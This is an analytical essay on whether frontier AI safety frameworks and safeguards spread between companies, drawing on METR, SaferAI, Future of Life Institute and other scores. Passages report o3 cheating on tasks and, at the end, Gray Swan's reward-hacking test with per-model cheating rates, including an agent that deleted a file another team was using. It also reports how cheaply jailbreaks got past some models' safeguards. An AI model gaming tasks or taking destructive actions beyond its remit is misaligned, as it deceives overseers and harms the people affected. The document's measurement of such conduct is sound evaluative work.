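If companies adopt frameworks to avoid looking worse than their competitors, the pressure on the holdouts should have been greatest right after the Paris summit, because twelve companies had frameworks, METR was keeping a public list, and The Midas Project was grading companies. METR added no new companies to its list in the following nine months.

The stall in adoption fits poorly with the idea that each adoption makes the next one more likely. But it may have happened partly because the companies to which the promise clearly applied had already adopted frameworks. Several of the remaining signatories were not building models near the frontier, and IBM, for example, was unlikely to face much pressure from journalists or recruits over its lack of a plan for a model that might help make biological weapons.

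That explanation doesn't work for Mistral or Z.ai. Both are among the nine developers in the 2026 AI Safety Index, for which the Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026. Neither had published a framework by then, more than two years after signing in Seoul. Alibaba and DeepSeek hadn't published one either, but they had never signed. The other five developers in the Index, all American, had frameworks. Outside the United States, the practice did reach Naver, G42 and Cohere, but not the largest developers.

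The three Chinese developers had all signed a different set of commitments, which a research institute under China's industry ministry published in 2024. Signatories agree to test their models and assess how people might misuse them in frontier fields. Signing didn't lead any of the three to publish its own framework, in large part because of their government and their market.

Mistral has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so it may have internal procedures that outsiders haven't seen. Its status as a holdout matters more than it did in 2024. In October 2026, Mistral launched a preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, which it says ranks in the top five worldwide on an independent index of cybersecurity skill. Mistral advertises that the model will carry out security tasks that leading Claude and GPT models refuse. Before releasing the weights,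 it planned to have security experts and state authorities attack the model to find its weaknesses, work that a safety framework would normally describe.

The companies with frameworks keep revising them. By November 2026, METR's *Published company policies* listed nine versions of Anthropic's RSP, the latest numbered 3.4. Google DeepMind and Meta both issued new versions of their frameworks in April 2026. Implementation has been slower. The Institute describes Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, based at least partly on what the companies told it. It describes implementation at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress.

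Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, so new frameworks from large American developers now provide little evidence about voluntary adoption. METR's December 2025 count is therefore close to a final count for the voluntary period in the United States. It included twelve companies, among them every leading American developer, with no additions after the first wave.

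### Did the others copy Anthropic?

OpenAI is the developer most likely to have copied Anthropic directly. It published its framework three months after Anthropic published the RSP, before anyone had made it promise one. But Anthropic's leaders had spent about three months on the RSP. If OpenAI needed as long, it must have started around the time the RSP came out, or perhaps earlier.

That autumn, others were also promoting the idea, including METR, which was already advising several organizations. On 27 October, just over five weeks after the RSP appeared, the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* reported that several companies were already carrying out "responsible capability scaling", the government's name for the same approach. OpenAI may have moved quickly because it copied Anthropic, or because the two companies were working on the same idea at the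 same time, with some of the same advice.

The wording of the later frameworks suggests that companies drew on earlier documents. Magic's policy lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" as one of its four main dangers, the phrase METR had used in its proposal. Microsoft rates dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical, the same four levels as OpenAI's first framework. Google DeepMind built its framework around "Critical Capability Levels", and Amazon later built one around "Critical Capability Thresholds". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes all of these passages.

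Shared vocabulary alone is weak evidence of copying, since many organizations rate risks from low to critical. But it is consistent with companies borrowing from whichever earlier framework suited them. If OpenAI was following Anthropic, Anthropic could still deserve some credit for what Microsoft took from OpenAI, though each extra step makes that credit harder to establish.

METR says on its website that it prototyped the approach and that many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea. It also writes sample frameworks and offers to help companies considering one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has published guidance on what a framework should contain. A company that started writing its framework in 2024 therefore had plenty of help available, even if it never studied the RSP.

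### Deadlines and government pressure

Anthropic's framework had been public since September 2023, so its example can't explain why at least six of the twelve companies published theirs in February 2025. If the other eleven had published at random times between October 2023 and March 2025, there would have been fewer than one new framework per month on average.

The obvious reason the burst came in February 2025 is that the companies had promised to publish by then. In Granovetter's model, one company's decision can set off several others, so a sudden burst can happen without a deadline, but it could have come in any month.

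Amazon, Meta and Microsoft offer the most useful comparison. In September 2023, the British technology secretary asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists responsible capability scaling first among the nine areas the request covered. According to LBC's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023), six companies answered: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

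By the end of October 2023, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could read Anthropic's policy, and a government had asked them what they were doing about the same problem. Fifteen months later, none of them had published a framework. All three then published one in the month their promise to do so fell due. Anthropic's policy had been available throughout, but since October 2023 they had also committed to a deadline.

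These companies' models had also improved, making the dangers less hypothetical, and more of their rivals had frameworks. Meta might have planned a framework anyway and held it back for the summit, where it would get more attention. The timing is therefore strong evidence that the deadline determined when these companies published, but somewhat weaker evidence that it determined whether they published at all.

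The Seoul summit may have influenced even Google DeepMind's framework, which the company published on 17 May 2024, four days before the announcement in Seoul. Of the eleven followers, only OpenAI and Magic published their frameworks when they had not made a summit promise and were not about to make one. Magic didn't appear on the government's list of signatories until about seven months after it published its framework.

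Government pressure and competition could have worked together here. The Seoul commitments led people to expect a framework from each signatory, and set a deadline after which everyone could see who had not published one. This raised P in the adoption condition, the penalty for being an exception. No government fined the companies that missed the deadline, so those that met it probably wanted mainly to avoid looking bad next to the others. That is one of the mechanisms Amodei describes, but governments had to organize it.

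### Expected laws

Companies might also have written frameworks because they expected the law to require them soon. That explanation fits the first round of publication less well than the summit deadline does. California's SB 1047, which would have required safety plans, was moving through the legislature in the summer of 2024, but only Magic and Naver published frameworks around that time. The rush came in February 2025, months after the governor vetoed the bill.

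In Europe, the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). No new company joined METR's list when the rules took effect. But Meta revised its framework that July and xAI finished its own in August, so the approach of the rules may have encouraged companies to improve documents they already had.

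The link with law is clearer in 2026. The Future of Life Institute connects the fuller frameworks that American developers have published to approaching deadlines in the United States and Europe. Anthropic, which started the practice voluntarily, now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for regulators alongside the RSP. That framework's definition of large-scale harm includes an incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion in damage, figures that also appear in California's law. Anthropic says the RSP uses "catastrophic" for far more extreme outcomes, such as threats to human existence.

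Expected laws could still have influenced the earlier decision to sign in Seoul. A company might join a voluntary pledge to make legislation seem unnecessary, or to ensure that any legislation resembles the company's existing practices. The publication dates can't show whether this happened, because a company with either motive would have published when the pledge required it.

### The missing comparison

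Measuring Anthropic's influence properly would require knowing what the other companies would have published if the same summits had taken place but the RSP had never existed. Nobody can observe that, and the available substitutes all have problems.

Alibaba and DeepSeek could read the RSP as easily as Meta could, but they didn't sign the Seoul commitments and haven't published frameworks. This suggests that Anthropic's example has little effect without a promise or some pressure at home. However, the two companies also differ from Meta in their customers, critics and government, and any of these differences could explain why they haven't published frameworks.

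All twelve companies on METR's list signed the Seoul commitments, ten of them at the summit and Magic and Nvidia later. Comparing signatories with other companies still can't show whether signing led them to adopt frameworks, because companies that already liked the idea were presumably more willing to promise one. Mistral and Z.ai also signed but aren't on the list, even though they faced the same deadline as Meta and had the same examples to work from. Something besides signing must have made the difference, such as how much each company expected to lose by being absent from the list.

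Anthropic may also have influenced its rivals through governments. Amodei presented the RSP at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Seoul commitments, made six months later, included thresholds, protections tied to them, and a promise to stop if the protections fell short. These are central parts of both the RSP and METR's proposal. If British officials took the idea from either one, that document influenced the February 2025 frameworks, even if nobody at Amazon or Microsoft was trying to keep up with Anthropic. But British officials were already discussing responsible scaling in September 2023, so they may have learned of it from METR or developed part of it themselves.

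This would fit the second of Karnofsky's goals, a testbed for regulation, better than it fits a race among companies to be safer. It would also mean that the result depended on governments being willing to hold a series of summits and ask for signatures. Example and advocacy may have been enough for OpenAI and Magic, but at least six other companies published only when a public promise came due, and six of the original sixteen signatories missed the deadline. An account from inside Meta or Microsoft of when drafting began and who asked for it would help establish the cause more than another count of documents would.

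## How much of the content spread with the documents

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* provides the simplest comparison of the twelve published frameworks' contents, checking each for nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Protections for released models | 12 | None |
| Some form of internal or outside oversight | 12 | None |
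| A plan for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Security for the model's weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| When and how often to test | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

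METR looked for nine elements in twelve frameworks and found 89 of the 108 possible entries, or 82 percent. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 contain all nine. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia account for 13 of the 19 missing entries, and none of the three is among the nine developers in the AI Safety Index. By this count, the content spread almost as widely as the documents did, at least among the leading American developers.

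The universal elements are fairly easy for a company to adopt. Nearly every company with an AI product already has some protections on it, and a plan to update a document is a small commitment. The two rarest elements can cost a company money by delaying its products. A company that tries hard to draw out a model's full ability is more likely to find something that delays the launch, and a promise to halt development can hold up the next product as well.

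Companies also agree more about some dangers than about others. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons. Only six clearly cover AI that automates AI research, and Meta's is not among them.

An element can also change as it spreads. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all have capability thresholds, but Meta's treats rivals' models differently. Anthropic's 2023 rule bars counting them in its baseline. OpenAI similarly compares its model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its model's help with a world without generative AI. Meta instead asked, in the version METR quotes, whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a careless rival had already released a model that could do the same, Meta could argue that its own was no longer unique, which could make its threshold easier to satisfy.

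### Scoring the promises

The study that gave the twelve frameworks a median score of 18 percent came from SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in AI risk management. Its researchers looked for much more than METR did, using 65 weighted criteria in four areas that count equally: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance, meaning who makes the decisions and who checks them. A criterion that a company ignored scored 0, a bare mention scored 10, and a full and detailed commitment scored 100. "We will" scored higher than "we may consider". Two researchers divided the first round of scoring, and two others reviewed the results.

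| Company | METR's elements, out of nine | SaferAI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

The two rankings are similar, but a company can have every element on METR's list and still score poorly with SaferAI. Microsoft has all nine elements, and its SaferAI score is about half of Anthropic's.

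Safety policies that cover the same subject can differ widely in detail. METR counts xAI among the eleven companies that cover the protection of model weights. SaferAI gave xAI a 0 on the same subject because the company wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Amazon, which wrote almost three pages and named specific encryption standards, scored 74.

The timing of tests is a similar case. METR found that nine frameworks addressed it, but SaferAI gave seven of the twelve companies 10 percent or less for it, so at least four of METR's nine must have been very vague. Anthropic got full marks for setting both a time interval and an amount of added computing power. Naver came close, with tests every three months or whenever performance grows sixfold. This closely resembles Anthropic's 2023 schedule, which had the same interval and a fourfold trigger, and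 it may be the best example of one company borrowing a specific provision from another. But METR found no capability thresholds in Naver's framework, so Naver seems to have taken the schedule without the thresholds it was designed for.

### The peer ceiling

SaferAI also calculated the score a company would get if it adopted the best commitment any company had made on each criterion. Suppose there were two companies and two equally weighted criteria. The first company scores 80 on security and 20 on audits, for an average of 50. The second scores 10 on security and 60 on audits, for an average of 35. A company that copied the better commitment on each criterion would score 80 and 60, for an average of 70. This average is the peer ceiling, and for the twelve real companies it is 54 percent.

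The ceiling separates two reasons for low scores. The 46 points above it are for commitments that no company has made in full, so no company could earn them by copying. The 54 points below it are for commitments that at least one company has already published. If all twelve companies had copied the best of what their peers had written, each would score 54. The median company scores 18, a third of that, so the missing 36 points roughly measure how much of the content has not spread.

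Anthropic itself is 20 points below the ceiling. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI got the top score. So Anthropic has also failed to copy some practices, although Amodei wants good practices to spread from whichever company starts them.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap, in points | Median as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
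| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 | 27% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | 33 | 39% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 | 34% |
| Analyzing risks | 17% | 39% | 22 | 44% |

Governance has the widest gap by either measure. SaferAI suggests that this is because companies can borrow from older industries. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have had risk committees and auditors for decades, so an AI company can find examples of strong provisions there. Nobody has a comparable tradition of deciding how much catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable, or of measuring it, so companies may still have to invent good methods of risk analysis.

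That explains the high ceiling better than the low median. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 percent for setting out how they decide whether to develop or release a model, but very few gave anyone else much power to object. Only G42 had a formal risk committee of managers, and only Anthropic clearly had an executive whose job was to oversee the framework. Seven companies scored 0 on internal audits. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

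A risk committee costs very little compared with training a model, so money is probably not the main obstacle. Executives may be reluctant to share control, an obstacle that a search for inexpensive safety measures could easily overlook. Large companies such as Microsoft and Amazon may instead have ordinary committees and auditors that they didn't think to describe in a document about AI.

### What the scores leave out

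SaferAI scored only the frameworks, so its scores are too low for a company with careful staff and a thin document, and too high for one that breaks its promises. xAI, for example, had promised to share test results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. The researchers also scored whether a company had made a commitment and how specific it was, but could not tell whether it would work. A company could earn points for a precise threshold set too high to catch anything.

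The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had much longer to develop their methods. SaferAI chose them as goals to aim for, so Anthropic's score of 34 percent doesn't mean it failed at basic risk management. The gap between the median and the ceiling is less affected by this problem because it compares AI companies with one another. It could still mislead if companies had all copied a practice that has no equivalent in aviation, because the 65 criteria might not include it.

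The ceiling is probably a little too high. It combines the best of twelve scores on each criterion, so a scorer's generous mistakes tend to raise it, while harsh mistakes often make no difference. Some of the best commitments may also have been easy to make, since a company far from the frontier can promise strict audits of dangerous models without expecting to build one. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which finished third.

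The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite of the RSP in February 2026. During the study, xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks, and SaferAI found that some commitments had become weaker. A later study might find that the documents have become more similar for reasons that have little to do with rivalry. METR (2025), for example, took most of its sample framework from the European Union's code of practice. Companies that use the sample could end up with much the same framework without reading one another's.

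### When every company signs the same words

Safety frameworks differ partly because each company writes its own. In 2023, the White House instead got companies to agree to one text with eight voluntary commitments. The companies agreed, among other things, to attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect model weights, and report publicly on what their models can do. Seven companies signed in July 2023, two months before the RSP came out. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

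In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently answered every question for each company. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

Companies that signed identical commitments did very different amounts of visible work. The average score was just over half. OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80, Google 77 and Microsoft 73, while Apple scored 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores and averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 for the other companies. Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45.

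Companies did best on commitments that already served their interests. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, which also advertises those models. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17 percent and eleven companies scored 0.

A 0 here means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had not promised to publish details of their security, and publishing too many could help a thief. A few of the sixteen hardly develop models at all, so they had little to protect. High scores can be misleading too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and sound, but Wang and colleagues gave eight of them the points automatically because they had no model that produced either.

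The study also has no measurement from before the companies signed. OpenAI and Anthropic may have scored well because they were already doing most of what the White House wanted. The researchers suspect that the commitments fitted the early signers' businesses better. The scores do show that more than a year after most of them had signed, many companies had still not caught up with the leaders in any way an outsider could check.

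### Openness since 2023

Transparency ought to be one of the easier practices to spread, since outsiders can see at once who has disclosed what. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured it three times. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that the average had fallen to just over 40.

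Part of that fall comes from the measurement, because the researchers rewrote many of the questions and added companies that had never taken part, including xAI, which scored 14. But earlier participants' scores also fell. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Harder questions may account for the smaller losses, but some companies had also stopped disclosing certain information. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies, published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

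The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues think that large companies want to avoid an especially low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. If so, the penalty for being an exception affects companies only near the bottom of the ranking. Companies would copy each other enough to avoid standing out, but not enough to come close to IBM's score of 95.

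That guess is plausible for five companies, but it doesn't describe the whole group. xAI evidently accepted a very low score. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences mainly to how much each company cares about transparency, and sees little sign of industry-wide pressure. The type of customer may also matter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies selling mainly to other businesses disclosed far more than the rest about how they built their models. IBM is one of them, and it doesn't compete with ChatGPT for users, so its example may put little pressure on OpenAI.

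### Are the companies converging?

If weaker companies were copying the substance of the leaders' practices, their grades should move toward the leaders'. The Future of Life Institute graded eight developers on evidence up to November 2025, and again on evidence up to June 2026. Its scale runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The earlier grades for safety frameworks come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

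| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, winter 2025 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | F | D− |
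| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | Not graded | F |

Only Meta moved toward the top. The average of the three leaders hardly changed, at 2.35 in winter and 2.32 in summer, while the average of the other five fell from 1.08 to 0.84. The gap between the groups therefore grew from about 1.3 points to about 1.5. In December 2025, the Institute had already announced in the headline of a press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), that the top performers were widening the gap.

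Meta's rise partly reflects real improvements. The reviewers praised a more detailed framework, with better work on how an attack might unfold, and noted that Meta had run more tests. It is less clear that Meta was copying anyone, because SaferAI had already given Meta's older framework the highest score of the twelve for that kind of threat modeling.

The framework grades also depend on factors outside the frameworks. Alibaba Cloud went from an F to a D− without publishing a framework, partly because the reviewers gave it credit for having a safety team. Anthropic's grade rose even though reviewers criticized its retreat on the pause commitment, so a better grade doesn't mean a company kept its most demanding promise.

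Small changes in the overall grades mean very little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points. The Institute had eight reviewers in winter and seven in summer, and six people served both times. Reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, and not all of them graded every area. The Institute also added two indicators on harm, one about serious incidents and one about military use. The new indicators can't explain xAI's fall, because it already had an F for current harms.

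The survey is a bigger problem. The Future of Life Institute sends each company 35 questions to fill gaps in the public record. According to the Institute, xAI answered in winter and Meta didn't. In summer it was the other way round. Meta's overall score was the only one to rise, and xAI's was one of the two that fell furthest, so the survey may explain part of both changes. Sixteen of the questions are about whistleblowing, which counts toward the governance grade, and xAI's grade there fell from a D to an F. By not answering, xAI became less open, but it may also have made the rest of its safety work look worse than it was.

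DeepSeek did not answer either time, yet its score fell by more than half. A stricter panel could explain some of the drop, but stricter reviewers would probably also have marked down Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose scores barely moved.

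## Which working safeguards and disclosures rivals copied

Scores for safety frameworks don't cover the safeguards that companies run. Those safeguards may be the best evidence for the race to the top, and their launch dates help show who acted first.

### Protections against biological misuse

Supporters of the theory could start with the filters that Anthropic switched on with Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the company announced them on 22 May 2025. Anthropic wanted only to stop people from extracting long chains of help with weapons of mass destruction, and accepted that someone might still get a single, commonly available fact. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic said it hoped its detailed report would help others in the industry build similar protections.

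OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) described a similar set of protections 27 days later: monitors on every product that uses its frontier models, blocking of answers that look unsafe, attacks by expert testers, and limits on data leaving its systems. Judging by the dates alone, OpenAI seems to have copied these protections very quickly.

But OpenAI had part of this running before Anthropic's announcement. On 17 April, Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models*, reported that the company had put a monitor for biological and chemical threats on two new models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) dates the models' system card to 16 April, 36 days before Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI had concluded that neither model reached its "High" threshold, the point at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a biological or chemical threat.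 So both companies added protections before they had established that a model needed them.

The launch dates don't show who started work first. When Anthropic launched its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it warned that later models might need stronger protections, and both companies must have been preparing for some time. Their models were improving at similar rates, so they could have reached the same decision within weeks of each other even if neither had paid attention to the other.

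That is roughly how OpenAI explained its own decision. It said it expected upcoming models to reach the High threshold, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, identified o3's successors as such models in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention Anthropic, but that is weak evidence against copying because companies rarely credit competitors in public.

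Anthropic may still have had an indirect influence. Under its safety framework, OpenAI won't release a High model until it is confident that it has sufficiently reduced the risks, which gave it a reason to have filters ready. OpenAI published the first version of that framework three months after the RSP. If the RSP prompted the framework, Anthropic deserves some credit for safeguards that OpenAI launched 16 months later. This is plausible, but nobody has established that the RSP prompted the framework.

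Other companies also added safeguards in 2025, as Bengio and colleagues found, but some safeguards work better than others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, compares how much an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while an attacker could get past those of Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each.

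FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard using only defenses that developers already run in their products. Google and xAI therefore didn't need to invent new defenses to do better, although adapting a rival's defense to a different product can take a lot of work.

The security company Gray Swan has newer results for Google in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeds. For models released in November 2026, the chance was 2.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Google's newest model therefore usually resists a single attempt, but attackers can keep trying, and Gray Swan found that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. These figures don't show that Google improved after July, because FAR.AI used a different test.

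### What the RSP changed inside Anthropic

The evidence that the RSP changed Anthropic is stronger than the evidence that it changed any rival. The evidence about Anthropic comes mainly from Karnofsky, who in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits the policy for the company's filters.

His explanation is mostly about coordination. Good filters require many things to go right at once, across teams with different managers and priorities, so the result is weak if only some teams treat the work as urgent. Everyone knew from the RSP that the company's leaders had publicly committed to the goal. Researchers prioritized the filters largely because of the RSP, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions across the company that might affect the filters.

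Publishing a report on the protections also helped. Karnofsky says writing it showed the company where its biggest weaknesses were. Later, when staff considered changing how the filters worked or exempting a customer from them, someone would often point out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next update. This discouraged staff from weakening the protections but didn't forbid every change.

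Karnofsky saw this happen, but he helped design the RSP, so he has reason to think well of it. His account is more credible because he doubts whether the filters justified the effort. Strong protection on a few topics may be less useful than moderate protection on many. More than nine months after introducing the filters, and despite a well-funded randomized trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk they addressed was high.

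He considers the RSP's effect on security more mixed. It led Anthropic to expand its security work faster and to limit how quickly data can leave its systems, which he calls a pretty good bet. But he worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of threats. Employees also disagreed about whether the security standard was meant to stop a skilled insider from stealing a model.

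These doubts matter for the race to the top because a rival that copies a leader's safeguards also copies its priorities. If Anthropic put too many resources into preventing one kind of misuse, rivals that copied it quickly and faithfully would spread the mistake across the industry.

### Testing by outsiders before release

OpenAI is probably ahead of Anthropic in letting outsiders test its models. Before releasing o3 in April 2025, OpenAI gave early access to the US and British government AI institutes, METR, Apollo Research (which looks for deception) and the security company Pattern Labs. The British institute also got an early version of the model's safeguards. METR found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1 percent of task attempts, and OpenAI included that result in its system card.

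In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same C+ for assessing risk, but ranked OpenAI first because it ran a wider range of tests and used a more diverse group of outsiders. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had a "minimal external footprint" in risk assessment. If good practices spread from whichever company has them, Anthropic should be catching up with OpenAI. Amodei's promise in September 2026 to give outside evaluators ongoing access would count as catching up, if Anthropic carries it out well.

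Outside testing changed one recent model before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group got access to the model on 26 October, 22 days before the public did. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and also runs separate filters around it. SecureBio found that, with the filters off, an early version rarely refused one kind of dangerous request. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request in the test. Versions with full safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so the public may never have faced this danger, but SecureBio's testing led OpenAI to repair a second layer of protection.

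This kind of testing still has serious limits. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their testers, which may make the testers less independent. OpenAI has also said that its employees had been using a model widely for some time before outside testers finished examining it.

Rivalry is only one possible reason for the practice. Two of the five groups that tested o3 were government institutes set up partly to test models, and any leading developer that wanted a good relationship with those governments had reason to cooperate with the institutes.

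### Documents on intended behavior

In May 2023, Anthropic published a "constitution", a list of principles that it used to train Claude. A year later, OpenAI published its Model Spec, a more detailed account of how its models should behave. Anthropic followed in January 2026 with a much longer constitution. Neither company was responding to a legal deadline, and each new document went further than the other company's last one, so this sequence looks quite like the race Amodei describes.

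The dates establish only the order of events. OpenAI had its own reasons to write down how ChatGPT should behave, since users and politicians constantly argued about its answers. A first-hand account of how the Model Spec was written would be much better evidence of whether OpenAI copied than the dates.

These documents can affect working safeguards. The answers to many questions about viruses have both medical and dangerous uses. OpenAI says its models answer such questions by following the Model Spec, which includes giving general explanations but leaving out actionable steps. Anyone can read that rule and test whether a model follows it.

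The Future of Life Institute considers Anthropic the industry leader in this kind of openness because Anthropic publishes both its behavior documents and its system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model before a user's first message. Publishing a system prompt takes almost no work, so other companies could copy this practice quickly.

### Restricting models that are good at hacking

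In 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because it was so good at hacking. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mythos found thousands of unknown software flaws, including some in virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance. Some runs cost less than $50. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5, to the public with more safeguards, and that model prompted the Commerce Department's intervention in June.

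The Institute adds that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. This is poor evidence that OpenAI copied Anthropic, because the government had by then shown it was willing to intervene. Restricted release also predates Anthropic. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, when several of Anthropic's future founders worked there.

Mistral advertises that its models will do security tasks that its rivals' models refuse, an example of how a developer can benefit from not adopting its rivals' safeguards. Many of these tasks are legitimate, since companies hire experts to attack their own systems, and a model that refuses too much is useless for this work.

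### Risk Reports

Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in February 2026, in the same rewrite of the RSP that dropped its pause commitment. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a system card covers a particular release, while a Risk Report assesses the total risk from all the company's public models and any internal models that could pose significant extra risk. A Risk Report also gives Anthropic's reasons for continuing to develop and release its models. Anthropic promises one every three to six months.

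Williams and Freund wrote in March 2026 that no other frontier company explained its internal models and its decisions in this structured way. There is no good evidence that any rival had published an equivalent by December. Even a very detailed system card from a rival would count only if it also assessed the company's models together and justified the decision to continue.

Ten months is too short to call the idea a failure. Meta took 17 months to publish a safety framework after Anthropic did, even with a summit deadline to meet. Copying will also become harder to identify, because California and the European Union expect companies to report broadly similar information under their rules. If OpenAI or Google starts publishing its own version, it may be reusing work it had to do for regulators.

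A Risk Report doesn't delay a product, but a rival that published one would have to say publicly how dangerous it thinks its models are, and its lawyers may object to that more than its engineers object to filters.

### What Anthropic took from others

Anthropic borrowed many of its security controls. It requires two people to approve access to a model's weights, allows only approved programs to run on certain machines, and checks changes to its systems more closely. Anthropic says these controls follow the best practices of other security-conscious organizations. Companies outside AI developed such controls to protect their own property, so Anthropic had good reason to adopt them whether or not its rivals did.

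Since February 2026, Anthropic has also promised in its RSP to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and can match them at a comparable cost. Williams and Freund think this supports a race to the top and want other companies to promise the same.

The promise is useful, but it has two weaknesses. Anthropic judges for itself whether the evidence is strong enough and the cost is comparable. Companies also keep many details of their protections secret, sometimes for good reason, so Anthropic may never learn that a rival has better protections.

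### How often AI agents cheat

If companies are converging on the same practical standards, their models should behave more alike. Gray Swan has tested 20 models for "reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to appear successful without doing the job properly. The models acted as agents, carrying out tasks with little supervision. In one case, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up storage space, and the agent deleted a large file that another team was still using.

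Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces and repeats each variant five times. These are some of the results from December 2026:

| Model | Company | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
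| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
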